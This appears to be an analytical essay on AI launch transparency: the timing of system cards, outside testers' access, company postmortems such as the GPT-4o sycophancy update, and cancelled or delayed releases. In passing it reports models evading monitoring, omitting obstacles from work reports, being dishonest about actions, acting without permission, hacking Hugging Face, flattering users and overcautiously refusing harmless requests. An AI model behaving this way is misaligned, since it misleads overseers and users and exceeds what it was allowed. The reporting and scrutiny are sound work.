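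Card dates can also mislead because companies tend to display the latest version. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists the Gemini 2.5 Pro card with the date June 27, 2025, 94 days after the experimental launch. But the first version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), preserved on another website, came out on April 16, 22 days after the launch.

Old versions can also contain promises that later ones lack. In the opening paragraph of the April card, Google promised regular reports on dangerous capabilities, "including one coming soon". By the May 9 version, Google had replaced that sentence with one about updating model cards from time to time. Google may have published the promised report by then, but someone who read only the later version would not know about the promise.

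Anthropic's changelogs make revisions easier to follow. The day after it published the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation from a different model and corrected the card's account of findings by an outside group, Eleos AI Research, to match the latest version of the group's report. Anthropic made a more important change on June 25, 2026, 16 days after the date on its card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, when it corrected the alignment risk in that card from "low" to "very low".

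### Ten launches compared

The table shows the number of days from when a model became available outside the company to its first known card. A negative number means the card came first. For GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, the experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, the table uses the commonly reported launch day.

| Model | Available outside the company | Card | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | May 13, 2024 | August 8, 2024 | 87 |
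| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 27, 2025 | February 27, 2025 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025, experimental; June 17, 2025, general | April 16, 2025 | 22 or −62 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | None at launch, and none planned | Not applicable |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025, "last updated" | At most 42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | November 18, 2025 | November 18, 2025 | 0 |
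| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 7, 2026, selected partners | April 7, 2026 | 0, or more if partners had it earlier |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | September 30, 2026, limited testers; October 13, 2026, general | October 13, 2026 | 13 or 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic) | November 9, 2026 | November 9, 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (OpenAI) | November 17, 2026 | November 17, 2026 | 0 |

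The longest gap is for GPT-4o, whose system card OpenAI published almost three months after announcing the model. Neowin's *Inside GPT-4o*, published the same day as the card, dates the announcement to May 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) came with a scorecard and the rule that only models scoring "medium" or below after safeguards could be released. People were already using the model before they could see how OpenAI had applied that rule to it.

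The figure for Grok 4 is an upper limit because xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) gives August 20 as the date of its last update, and an earlier version may have existed.

The gap for Gemini 4 Argon depends on whether limited testing counts as release. Google executive Koray Kavukcuoglu announced the model on September 30 as "rolling out soon" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Google was then giving access to a small group of testers working on cyber defence (Schenck, 2026, *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*). Google opened the model to everyone on October 13, the date on the card, as Kavukcuoglu announced in a second post.

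Launch dates are easiest to establish for the most recent models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on November 9, and METR linked to the finished system card the same day. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) is dated November 17, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives the same date for the release.

All four launches from 2026 had a card by the day of the main release. Of the six earlier launches, three had a late card or none if Gemini 2.5 Pro is counted from its experimental launch, and four did if Grok 4's date is also taken at face value. The improvement is probably real, but ten launches are too few to measure it. They are not a random sample either, since GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are famous partly because journalists noticed the missing cards.

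### How Google and OpenAI explained late and missing cards

In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google appeared to have broken promises to the US government and at international meetings by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card. A spokesperson replied that Google had completed its development tests and "assurance evaluations" before the release, and that a card was "forthcoming". Google first gave Fortune that answer on April 2, two weeks before the card came out. Google answered that it had tested the model, but the complaint was that it had not published the results.

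Google also relied on the model's "experimental" label. *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025) explained that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. The same reasoning can leave a model without any card. Google DeepMind's list has no entry for Gemini 2.0 Pro because, according to a footnote, Google released it only as an experimental model. The label is a fair warning that a product may be unreliable, but it is a weaker reason for withholding safety results when paying customers can use the model, because an experimental model can do the same harm as a finished one.

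Kahn and Nolan (2025) report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that when the model's card did appear, one AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google replied that it publishes a full technical report once per model family. On that schedule, people could use the first model in a family for months before the full report came out.

OpenAI gave a different reason for publishing no system card with GPT-4.1. A spokesperson said it was "not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report excerpted by AllSides (2025). The claim is plausible if "frontier" means the most capable models overall, but the launch was more than a routine update. In OpenAI's own comparisons, paid graders preferred GPT-4.1's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. The dispute is again about whether a commitment applied, which depends on the meaning of "frontier", a word OpenAI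 was free to interpret.

OpenAI had safety results for GPT-4.1, although it published no system card for the model. When GPT-4.1 later came to ChatGPT, VentureBeat reported that it scored 0.96 on jailbreak attempts written by people and 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, behind o3 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The scores don't show whether OpenAI ran those tests before April 14.

### How long outside testers had

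Outside testers are a partial check on the company's account, since they have less reason to make a launch look good. METR's published evaluations give the most detail on testers' access to models and show it has often been brief.

METR received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 a week before the model's release. It described its testing period for o3 and o4-mini as relatively short, and it used only simple software to help those models act as agents. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as expecting that more effort would have produced higher scores. GPT-5 apparently had the longest documented access period among recent models, according to miclchen's compilation, *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*.

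METR also tested an early version of Mythos Preview for a limited time in March 2026. It estimated that the model could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, with an uncertainty range of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. More time might not have narrowed that range much, because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the model.

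METR (2026) also could not set an upper limit on the abilities of the next model, Mythos 5, after running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and receiving a small amount of extra information from Anthropic. METR still judged that the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks.

METR had more access and information in September. It assessed Mythos 5.1 using ten business days of access with the model's reasoning visible, scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee (METR, 2026). It also had ten business days with Opus 5.5, on which it ran five tasks (METR, 2026). METR stated that this work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds, so METR's involvement is not proof of compliance.

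METR recorded its observations on Mythos 5.2 on September 23, 47 days before the launch (METR (2026)). That left plenty of time for the findings to affect the decision, but METR had tested an early snapshot. Testers often face this trade-off, because a company that shares a model early has time to act on their findings but may then change the model, while one that shares only the final version may have no time to fix anything. The GPT-4.5 test had both disadvantages, since the testers had an earlier version and only a week.

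The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by miclchen, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and test methods. METR had half that for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. This alone doesn't put Anthropic in breach of the code, because METR's work was only one part of the testing and the figure is guidance for typical cases.

According to miclchen's compilation, outside groups that Google did not name had "a number of weeks" with Gemini 1.5 Pro in early 2024. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, may have been one of them.

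Apollo's part in the launch of Claude Opus 4.6 is better documented. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because it expected developing the experiments to take a significant amount of time.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, contributed to two chapters of the GPT-6 Astra card, one on alignment and one on how well people can monitor the model. Those chapters show that the institute had access before the card came out, but their headings don't show how many days it had.

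Companies can also limit what testers publish. METR did the Claude evaluations of September and November unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summaries before METR signed off on the final text. The same text appears in the system card and on METR's website, so the two count as one source. Anthropic could also have vetoed *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which reviews the company's August report, but Anthropic made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

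Giving outside reviewers more access can leave the public with less evidence to check. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers saw much more internal information than they had when testing single models. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could disclose the redactions and share its main conclusions, but readers have to trust its interpretation of the evidence.

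### What a gap supports

A system card published after the model's launch shows that the company did not make publication a condition of launching. It is much weaker evidence that testing was unfinished, because slow writing, legal review or treating disclosure as a low priority would also delay a card.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that system cards come out late after 80% of launches with unfinished tests and 40% of launches with finished ones. A late card then has a likelihood ratio of 2. If one launch in five has unfinished tests, a late card raises the chance that a launch's tests were unfinished from 20% to 33%. The true rates are unknown, but the ratio can't be large if companies that have finished testing often publish late.

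The dates inside a system card can be more informative than its publication date. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *GPT-4o System Card*, pointed out that METR and Apollo evaluated GPT-4o after deployment, so their results could not have influenced the launch in May. Press reports based on insiders say that OpenAI squeezed a safety test of its own into a week. If they are right, OpenAI rushed its testing but was slow to publish the card.

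A system card published on launch day shows that the company had at least some results before the launch. But the company may have effectively decided to release the model before it had those results, by promising the model to customers and fixing the date, and the card would not show this.

Findings that led to a change are better evidence. According to the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI adjusted both models' refusals of high-risk requests after noticing that the models had become easier to jailbreak, so those results came early enough to affect the product. The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring in some tests, and that both models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work. OpenAI still launched both models. The card doesn't show whether OpenAI weighed these findings carefully and accepted the risk, or whether the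 findings never had a chance of delaying the launch.

### When publication became a legal duty

Until 2026, American companies published system cards largely because they had promised to. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 1, 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They can put all this in a system card. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

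The act would make both of the 2025 explanations harder to use. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so a company can't avoid the duty just by saying that it has a better model. The act also has no general exemption for experimental releases. It does exempt access given to third parties mainly to develop or evaluate a model, which might cover the testers who had Gemini 4 Argon 13 days before its card, depending on why Google gave them access. Selling an experimental model to ordinary subscribers would be much harder to fit under that exemption.

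Companies sign the European code voluntarily to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which began to apply to general-purpose models in August 2025. A signatory must give the European Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time it puts the model on the market, although it can sometimes send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later. It must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the AI Office may have a full report on launch day when the public has very little.

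Under its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI also uses the European Model Report as its Californian transparency report, and publishes details in a system card or elsewhere when a model launches. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether the Model Report needs an update. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if a more capable model is due within a month. At the current pace of releases, the last exception could apply often.

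Neither regime requires a company to publish when it finished testing or who approved the launch. A company can meet California's deadline by publishing its system card at the same time as it releases the model, even if the executives who chose the launch date never read the card.

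## Companies' own accounts of launches that went wrong or were held back

A company writes a system card before it knows how a launch will turn out. If the launch goes badly enough for the public to notice, the company sometimes publishes a postmortem. Postmortems are rarer than system cards, but they occasionally describe the decision to launch as well as the model. The fullest example is OpenAI's May 2, 2025, account of an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users.

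### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The update changed GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI had combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory and fresher data. During training, "reward signals" rate a model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds of answer that rate highly. This update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Besides flattering users, the new version fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

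Before launch, OpenAI ran its usual offline evaluations, vibe checks, safety evaluations and A/B test on the candidate. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. However, some expert testers worried about a change in tone and style, and some felt that the behaviour was slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet built that research into the release process.

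OpenAI had to decide whether the testers' impressions alone justified withholding an update that had good numbers. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users, and later called that decision a mistake. By Sunday, two days after the rollout ended, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage, and they later restored the older version.

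Nothing in this account suggests that OpenAI broke a rule, since it did not describe the vibe checks as launch-blocking.

OpenAI didn't report in its postmortem how often its testers feel that something is off, which makes it harder to judge whether the launch was careless or a reasonable decision that turned out badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers had doubts about 40 of 100 updates, and that 5 of those 40 turned out badly. An update they doubted would then have a 12.5% chance of turning out badly, and overriding their doubts would usually do no harm. If they had doubts about only 6 updates and 5 of those turned out badly, the chance would be 83%, and launching would look reckless. OpenAI wrote that it should have paid closer attention to its testers, but it made that judgment after it knew how the launch had gone.

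### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI's May 2 account was its second. It had published a shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, earlier the same week. In that first account, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and mentioned neither the testers' doubts nor the decision to launch despite them. Anyone who read only that version would have thought the fault was purely technical. Willison had criticised the first account as "relatively thin" but was delighted with the second, which reminded him of a good postmortem of a service outage. In his view, OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks.

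Even in the longer account, OpenAI wrote "we decided" without naming a person or committee. It did not say how many testers had doubts or whether any of them asked for a delay, and it described no written record of their concerns. It also did not mention a target date, so readers can't tell whether one influenced the decision.

Four former technology officials at US regulators and the Justice Department asked for some of this in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (July 2025). They wanted to know who was accountable for authorising the release, how the update had scored on OpenAI's safety metrics, what score it had needed, and which internal reports documented sycophancy. They also observed that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification of them.

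Georgetown Law's brief also cites a post on X by Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update had originally launched with a system message that had unintended effects. In the postmortem, OpenAI attributes the fault to training and mentions the system prompt only as part of the repair. Both may have contributed, but the difference is a reason to treat the postmortem's list of causes as provisional, and OpenAI itself called it an early assessment.

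### What the New York Times found

*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation published in November 2025, largely confirms the postmortem's outline. It is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously because they feared for their jobs. Engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores on intelligence and safety. The version that did best in A/B tests became known internally as HH. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, ran the vibe check. OpenAI released HH even though, according to one member of the team, Model Behavior had reported that it felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language.

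The article adds a possible commercial motive. Four employees told the reporters that users who had HH were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. By then, this return rate had become an important measure at the company. OpenAI's postmortem lists "usage patterns" among the things an A/B test measures, but says OpenAI launched the model because users liked it. A spokesperson told the Times that OpenAI tracks return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful. That may be true, but return visits also matter to a company's income, so the postmortem's explanation looks incomplete.

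The two accounts are hard to reconcile on one point. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" during hands-on testing, whereas three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had created a Slack channel to discuss it. Both statements could be literally true if the testers' formal feedback mentioned only tone while the discussion of sycophancy took place on Slack. OpenAI also acknowledged that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The Times's account of what the testers knew still deserves more weight, because three people described the channel and OpenAI had an interest in making the problem look hard to spot. The dated Slack messages would settle most of the question.

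The Times also reported on a second release decision, which the postmortem omits. OpenAI told users that they were back on an earlier version with "more balanced responses". Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify that version as GG, released in late March, and report that it was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. While the problem was in the news, it chose to give hundreds of millions of people a model with a milder form of the same fault, which may have been a sensible compromise.

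The reporters got closer than OpenAI did to identifying who was in charge. They write that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update, but they don't say who approved its launch. They describe that decision only by saying that performance metrics "won out over vibes". They also report no deadline for HH. They quote Turley warning staff about the greatest competitive pressure the company had ever seen, but he wrote that in October, six months later, so it is poor evidence of the pressure in April.

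The two accounts are only partly independent. The employees who spoke to the Times could have read the postmortem, and they spoke months after the events, when families had already sued OpenAI over deaths they linked to ChatGPT. Their agreement with the postmortem that the model felt off therefore adds less than it seems to. The name HH, the Slack channel and the return rates add more, because none of them appears in the postmortem.

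Some warnings are dropped without a formal rejection, so a postmortem is unlikely to record them. OpenAI's safety researchers studied heavy users of ChatGPT and suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and the idea lapsed for months.

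### Other postmortems

Most companies have explained what went wrong with their product but not how they decided to release it. In February 2024, Google switched off Gemini's ability to create pictures of people after it produced historically inaccurate images, such as racially diverse German soldiers from the Nazi era. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people without allowing for requests where a range was wrong. The model had also become overcautious and refused harmless requests. Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned, but did not discuss who had approved the feature's release three weeks earlier or on what evidence.

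xAI was more specific about the fault when its chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on X in July 2025. The company apologised and blamed a change to code "upstream" of the bot, which had been active for 16 hours and was separate from the language model itself. It even published the offending instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. Outsiders could therefore judge for themselves whether the instructions were a plausible cause. They could not learn who had reviewed the change, or whether anyone had tested it before it went live.

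In April 2026, Anthropic traced complaints about Claude's quality to three changes: a lower default setting for how much the model reasons, a bug that cleared its memory in old sessions, and an instruction to be briefer that made its coding worse. The bug was an accident, but Anthropic chose the other two changes, presumably to make responses faster, cheaper or shorter. By giving this technical explanation, it in effect admitted two poor product decisions.

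OpenAI also responded quickly to complaints about the 2026 launch of ChatGPT Work. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits it didn't get everything quite right with ChatGPT Work launch* reports that the company reset usage limits twice in one day and promised better default settings, a clearer interface and bug fixes. OpenAI also admitted that its launch messaging had focused too much on the new product. A company can fix all of these problems within weeks.

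At a dinner with reporters after the GPT-5 launch of August 2025, Altman admitted that "we totally screwed up some things on the rollout", according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Concedes GPT-5 Was a Misfire, Bets on GPT-6*. Users were angry that OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o, whose warmth many of them liked, and the company soon restored it for paying subscribers. Altman was more candid than companies are in most written postmortems, but his remark contains nothing about how OpenAI had reached the decision.

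An outside investigation can fill some of the gaps in a company's account. In August 2026, OpenAI reported on an internal model that had hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood Research published their own report alongside it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's report contained essentially none of its employees' reasoning.

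### How postmortems mislead, and when to believe them

Postmortems are a skewed sample of launches, because companies write them about failures that the public has noticed. The GPT-4o episode shows this within a single month. HH and GG were both too sycophantic, but OpenAI wrote its postmortem about HH, the version users mocked within hours of its release. GG's effects were harder to see. In March, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Counting postmortems is therefore a bad way to estimate how often companies release models against their testers' advice. It also misses launches that went ahead over objections and turned out fine.

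Companies also write with lawsuits and regulators in mind. Within three months of OpenAI's postmortem, the Georgetown brief, written by former officials, quoted the company's own admissions, including the remark about testers, to argue that it had released the update prematurely. Any company lawyer could foresee such use, and the safest course is to cut passages that show who knew what and when. The absence of names from a postmortem is therefore only weak evidence about how a company decides, since a cautious lawyer would remove them whether or not anyone had objected.

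Companies tend to report causes they can fix. A badly weighted reward signal, a missing test or an old piece of code has an obvious remedy that the company can announce in the same text, but a chief executive who insists on a date or a review team that product managers have learned to ignore does not. According to the Times, OpenAI's main conclusion from the HH episode was that it urgently needed tests for sycophancy. It did need them, and Anthropic, a competitor, had developed one in 2022. But the testers had noticed that something was wrong without such a test, so the lack of one cannot be the whole explanation.

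OpenAI's postmortem is still strong evidence on some points because it contains admissions that hurt the company. OpenAI had little reason to invent testers' doubts or to claim falsely that it launched despite them, so both are almost certainly true. Its stated reason for launching deserves less trust because it presents the mistake as listening too closely to users, which is a flattering mistake for a consumer company to admit.

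OpenAI's promises also vary in how easily outsiders can check them. The company promised to explicitly approve a model's behaviour before each launch and to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking one, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. Anyone can check whether release notes appear, but outsiders can learn that a poor result on deception stopped a launch only if OpenAI discloses it.

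### OpenAI's cancelled launch

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI explained why it had scrapped the planned October launch of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Its researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) in the Wall Street Journal. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

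This is the best public evidence that OpenAI has kept its 2025 promise. A poor result on deception, which the company had mostly just tracked in 2025, helped stop the release of a flagship model. The account is more specific than most because it includes a named official, two faults and the planned month of release, but it leaves out who made the decision and whether anyone argued for launching. Several outlets covered the story, but they count as one source. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026), for example, takes its facts from the Journal's report.

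Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, expected people to suspect that the cancellation was a publicity stunt, since talk of danger can make a product seem powerful. But Jackson pointed out that investors had been reacting badly to safety concerns, that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic, and that OpenAI was dropping the model a day before DevDay, its developer conference. A company that wanted attention had less damaging ways to get it. Jackson's main objection was that a private company should not be making such decisions alone.

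It is unclear how strict the new standard is. Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. On the day of the cancellation, the UK AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. A model can therefore be worse than its predecessor in an important way and still be released. This happened again on November 17, when OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra even though its own system card reported that the model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. That is close to the dishonesty Jain had described. OpenAI may have judged the new problem much milder, but it has not given outsiders a threshold they could use to check.

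The cancellation also delayed OpenAI less than it first appeared to. Jackson reported that OpenAI would keep using the same underlying model for later versions of GPT-6, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out between two and seven weeks after the planned debut. In effect, OpenAI postponed a release to fix it, which is the purpose of a launch-blocking test.

### Anthropic's limits and delays

Anthropic has made more announcements of this kind than its rivals, beginning with Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release in April 2026. Anthropic gave selected partners access through Project Glasswing so they could strengthen their defences before models with similar hacking abilities became widespread. The model's system card ran to 244 pages, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*.

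Outsiders can check several parts of this account. The general public could not buy the model, partners could test its hacking abilities, and a successor with safeguards became available to everyone in June. Outsiders can't check whether safety was the only reason for the limits. A shortage of computing power, for example, would also have made a small release attractive. Anthropic said that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. That makes the restraint voluntary and therefore more impressive, but it also means that the policy alone would have allowed a general release that Anthropic considered too dangerous.

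Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described three further measures in an essay on November 30, 2026, and press coverage partly conflated them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treats the six weeks as a delay to a model's public release. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, does the same, although the article mentions training. In the essay, the six-week delay applies to pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a model, which Anthropic postponed from November to January. Anthropic had also recently paused general releases, a separate measure that Amodei attributed to inadequate misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The third measure limited employees' use of one model while the company continued testing it. Only the pause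 in general releases is a release decision in the ordinary sense.

| What the company held back | Reason it gave | What outsiders can see | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Hacking abilities | Restricted access, and a safeguarded successor in June | That no other reason mattered |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception, and acting without permission | No launch in October | The test results, and who decided |
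| New Anthropic models, November 2026 | Inadequate misuse classifiers | No new general releases while the pause lasts | Which launches moved, and by how long |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Security and alignment | Almost nothing | That training would otherwise have begun |

In his remark about general releases, Amodei wrote that the pause had pushed back "some model launches". He did not name the models or give their original dates, so outsiders have no basis for measuring how much the company gave up. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 to everyone only three weeks before the essay, so the pause may have been very new, or may have covered other models.

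The training delay is harder still to verify. StanislavKrym (2026) posted the relevant passage on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. A commenter there asked how anyone could distinguish a real pause from a natural gap between training runs. If Anthropic had just finished pretraining one model, it might have planned to spend those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that faking a pause so publicly would be egregious enough for someone inside to blow the whistle. That is a reasonable argument against the pause being invented, but a weaker one against its being exaggerated, because an employee is unlikely to risk a career over whether a delay was six weeks or three.

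The size of the sacrifice is also disputed. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this slightly too low. The two figures measure different things, since a company can lose six weeks to a rival while barely delaying dangerous AI, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland expected a larger effect from a measure that got less attention, Anthropic's experiment of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next. He estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up as that research became more automated.

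A statement of restraint is most convincing when it hurts the company making it, as an admission of fault does. By that standard, Amodei's essay is weaker evidence than OpenAI's postmortem. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic had listed its shares on November 19 after raising $81 billion, the largest initial public offering on record. Nolan reported that the shares rose roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. She also described mounting criticism from AI safety researchers, including a coalition's statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. This criticism gave the company another reason to appear careful. The delay may have been sincere, but a company with purely commercial motives might have published much the same essay.

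Other parts of the announcement seem to require a bigger sacrifice from Anthropic. The company has moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that build its models, to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. Many employees would know if this were untrue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term, but adds that sometimes it doesn't, and that sometimes circumstances leave it no choice in ways that are not obvious.

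Anthropic's outside evaluators may provide better evidence. CyberScoop reports that METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have "employee-like access" to the company's models. If that access extends to training schedules and launch plans, they could establish whether Anthropic had intended to start pretraining in November and which launches it moved. The public would benefit only if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

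## Press reports based on insiders

Companies rarely disclose who objected to a launch or how little time testers had. The public usually learns this from employees who talk to reporters, as more than 40 current and former OpenAI staff did for the New York Times's investigation of the GPT-4o update. But readers can't question these employees and often don't know who they are.

### How reporters build such a story

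A press report based on insiders often starts with one person who has information about the company. The reporter then looks for other people who can confirm it, asks for documents, and puts the main claims to the company before publication. Even when a source is not named in the story, the reporter knows who it is, and at large newspapers an editor usually does too.

Insiders ask for anonymity because they could lose money or their jobs by talking. Roose (2024) reported in the New York Times that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company. Anyone who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused even though his shares were worth about $1.7 million. OpenAI has since promised to drop the clause, but current employees could still lose their jobs for talking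 to reporters.

"People familiar with the matter" could be engineers who tested the model, colleagues who heard about the tests secondhand, investors, or company officials who want to give their version anonymously. Reporters are often vague on purpose, because a precise description could identify someone. But they also like to show how good their sources are, so a vague phrase is slight evidence that the source lacked firsthand knowledge.

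Readers learn more when reporters describe their sources precisely. The reporters of the New Yorker's April 2026 profile of Sam Altman, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, distinguish "people on the call" from "one person briefed on the exchange". Phrases such as "source close to Anthropic" are much less informative. Willison (2026), in *They screwed us*, noted lots of them in an Axios story that he praised as a collection of "behind-the-scenes gossip".

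| Phrase | What it tells the reader | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "People familiar with the matter" | They know something about the events | Whether they were present, and who employs them |
| "People on the call" | They heard the conversation | How well they remember it, and what they want |
| "A person briefed on the exchange" | Someone else told them about it | Who told them, and how accurately |
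| "A source close to the company" | They have some connection with it | Whether they speak for it |
| "A copy obtained by the newspaper" | Reporters have the document | Who supplied it, and what that person held back |

The number of sources can also mislead. Three people who attended a meeting can each give their own account of it, which isn't possible if all three heard about it from the same colleague. Newspapers seldom explain how their sources learned what happened.

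### One week to test GPT-4o

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date in May. Three people familiar with the matter, who feared retaliation, told the Post that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to speed through a new testing protocol because OpenAI's leaders had already set the date. One of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began.

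Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A representative of the company's preparedness team, which ran the tests, spoke anonymously. He thought a week had been enough to complete them but admitted that the timing was "squeezed".

The representative also described the preparations. He realised in April that time would be tight, and agreed on a "fallback plan" with leaders including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, his team began rehearsing. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyse the results.

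Both sides therefore accept that the tests took a week, that this was uncomfortably short, and that the advisory group had to hurry. Held also said that OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future. An official defending the company had no reason to admit any of this if it were untrue, so it is about as certain as anything known about the launch. Nobody from OpenAI disputed the report of the party either.

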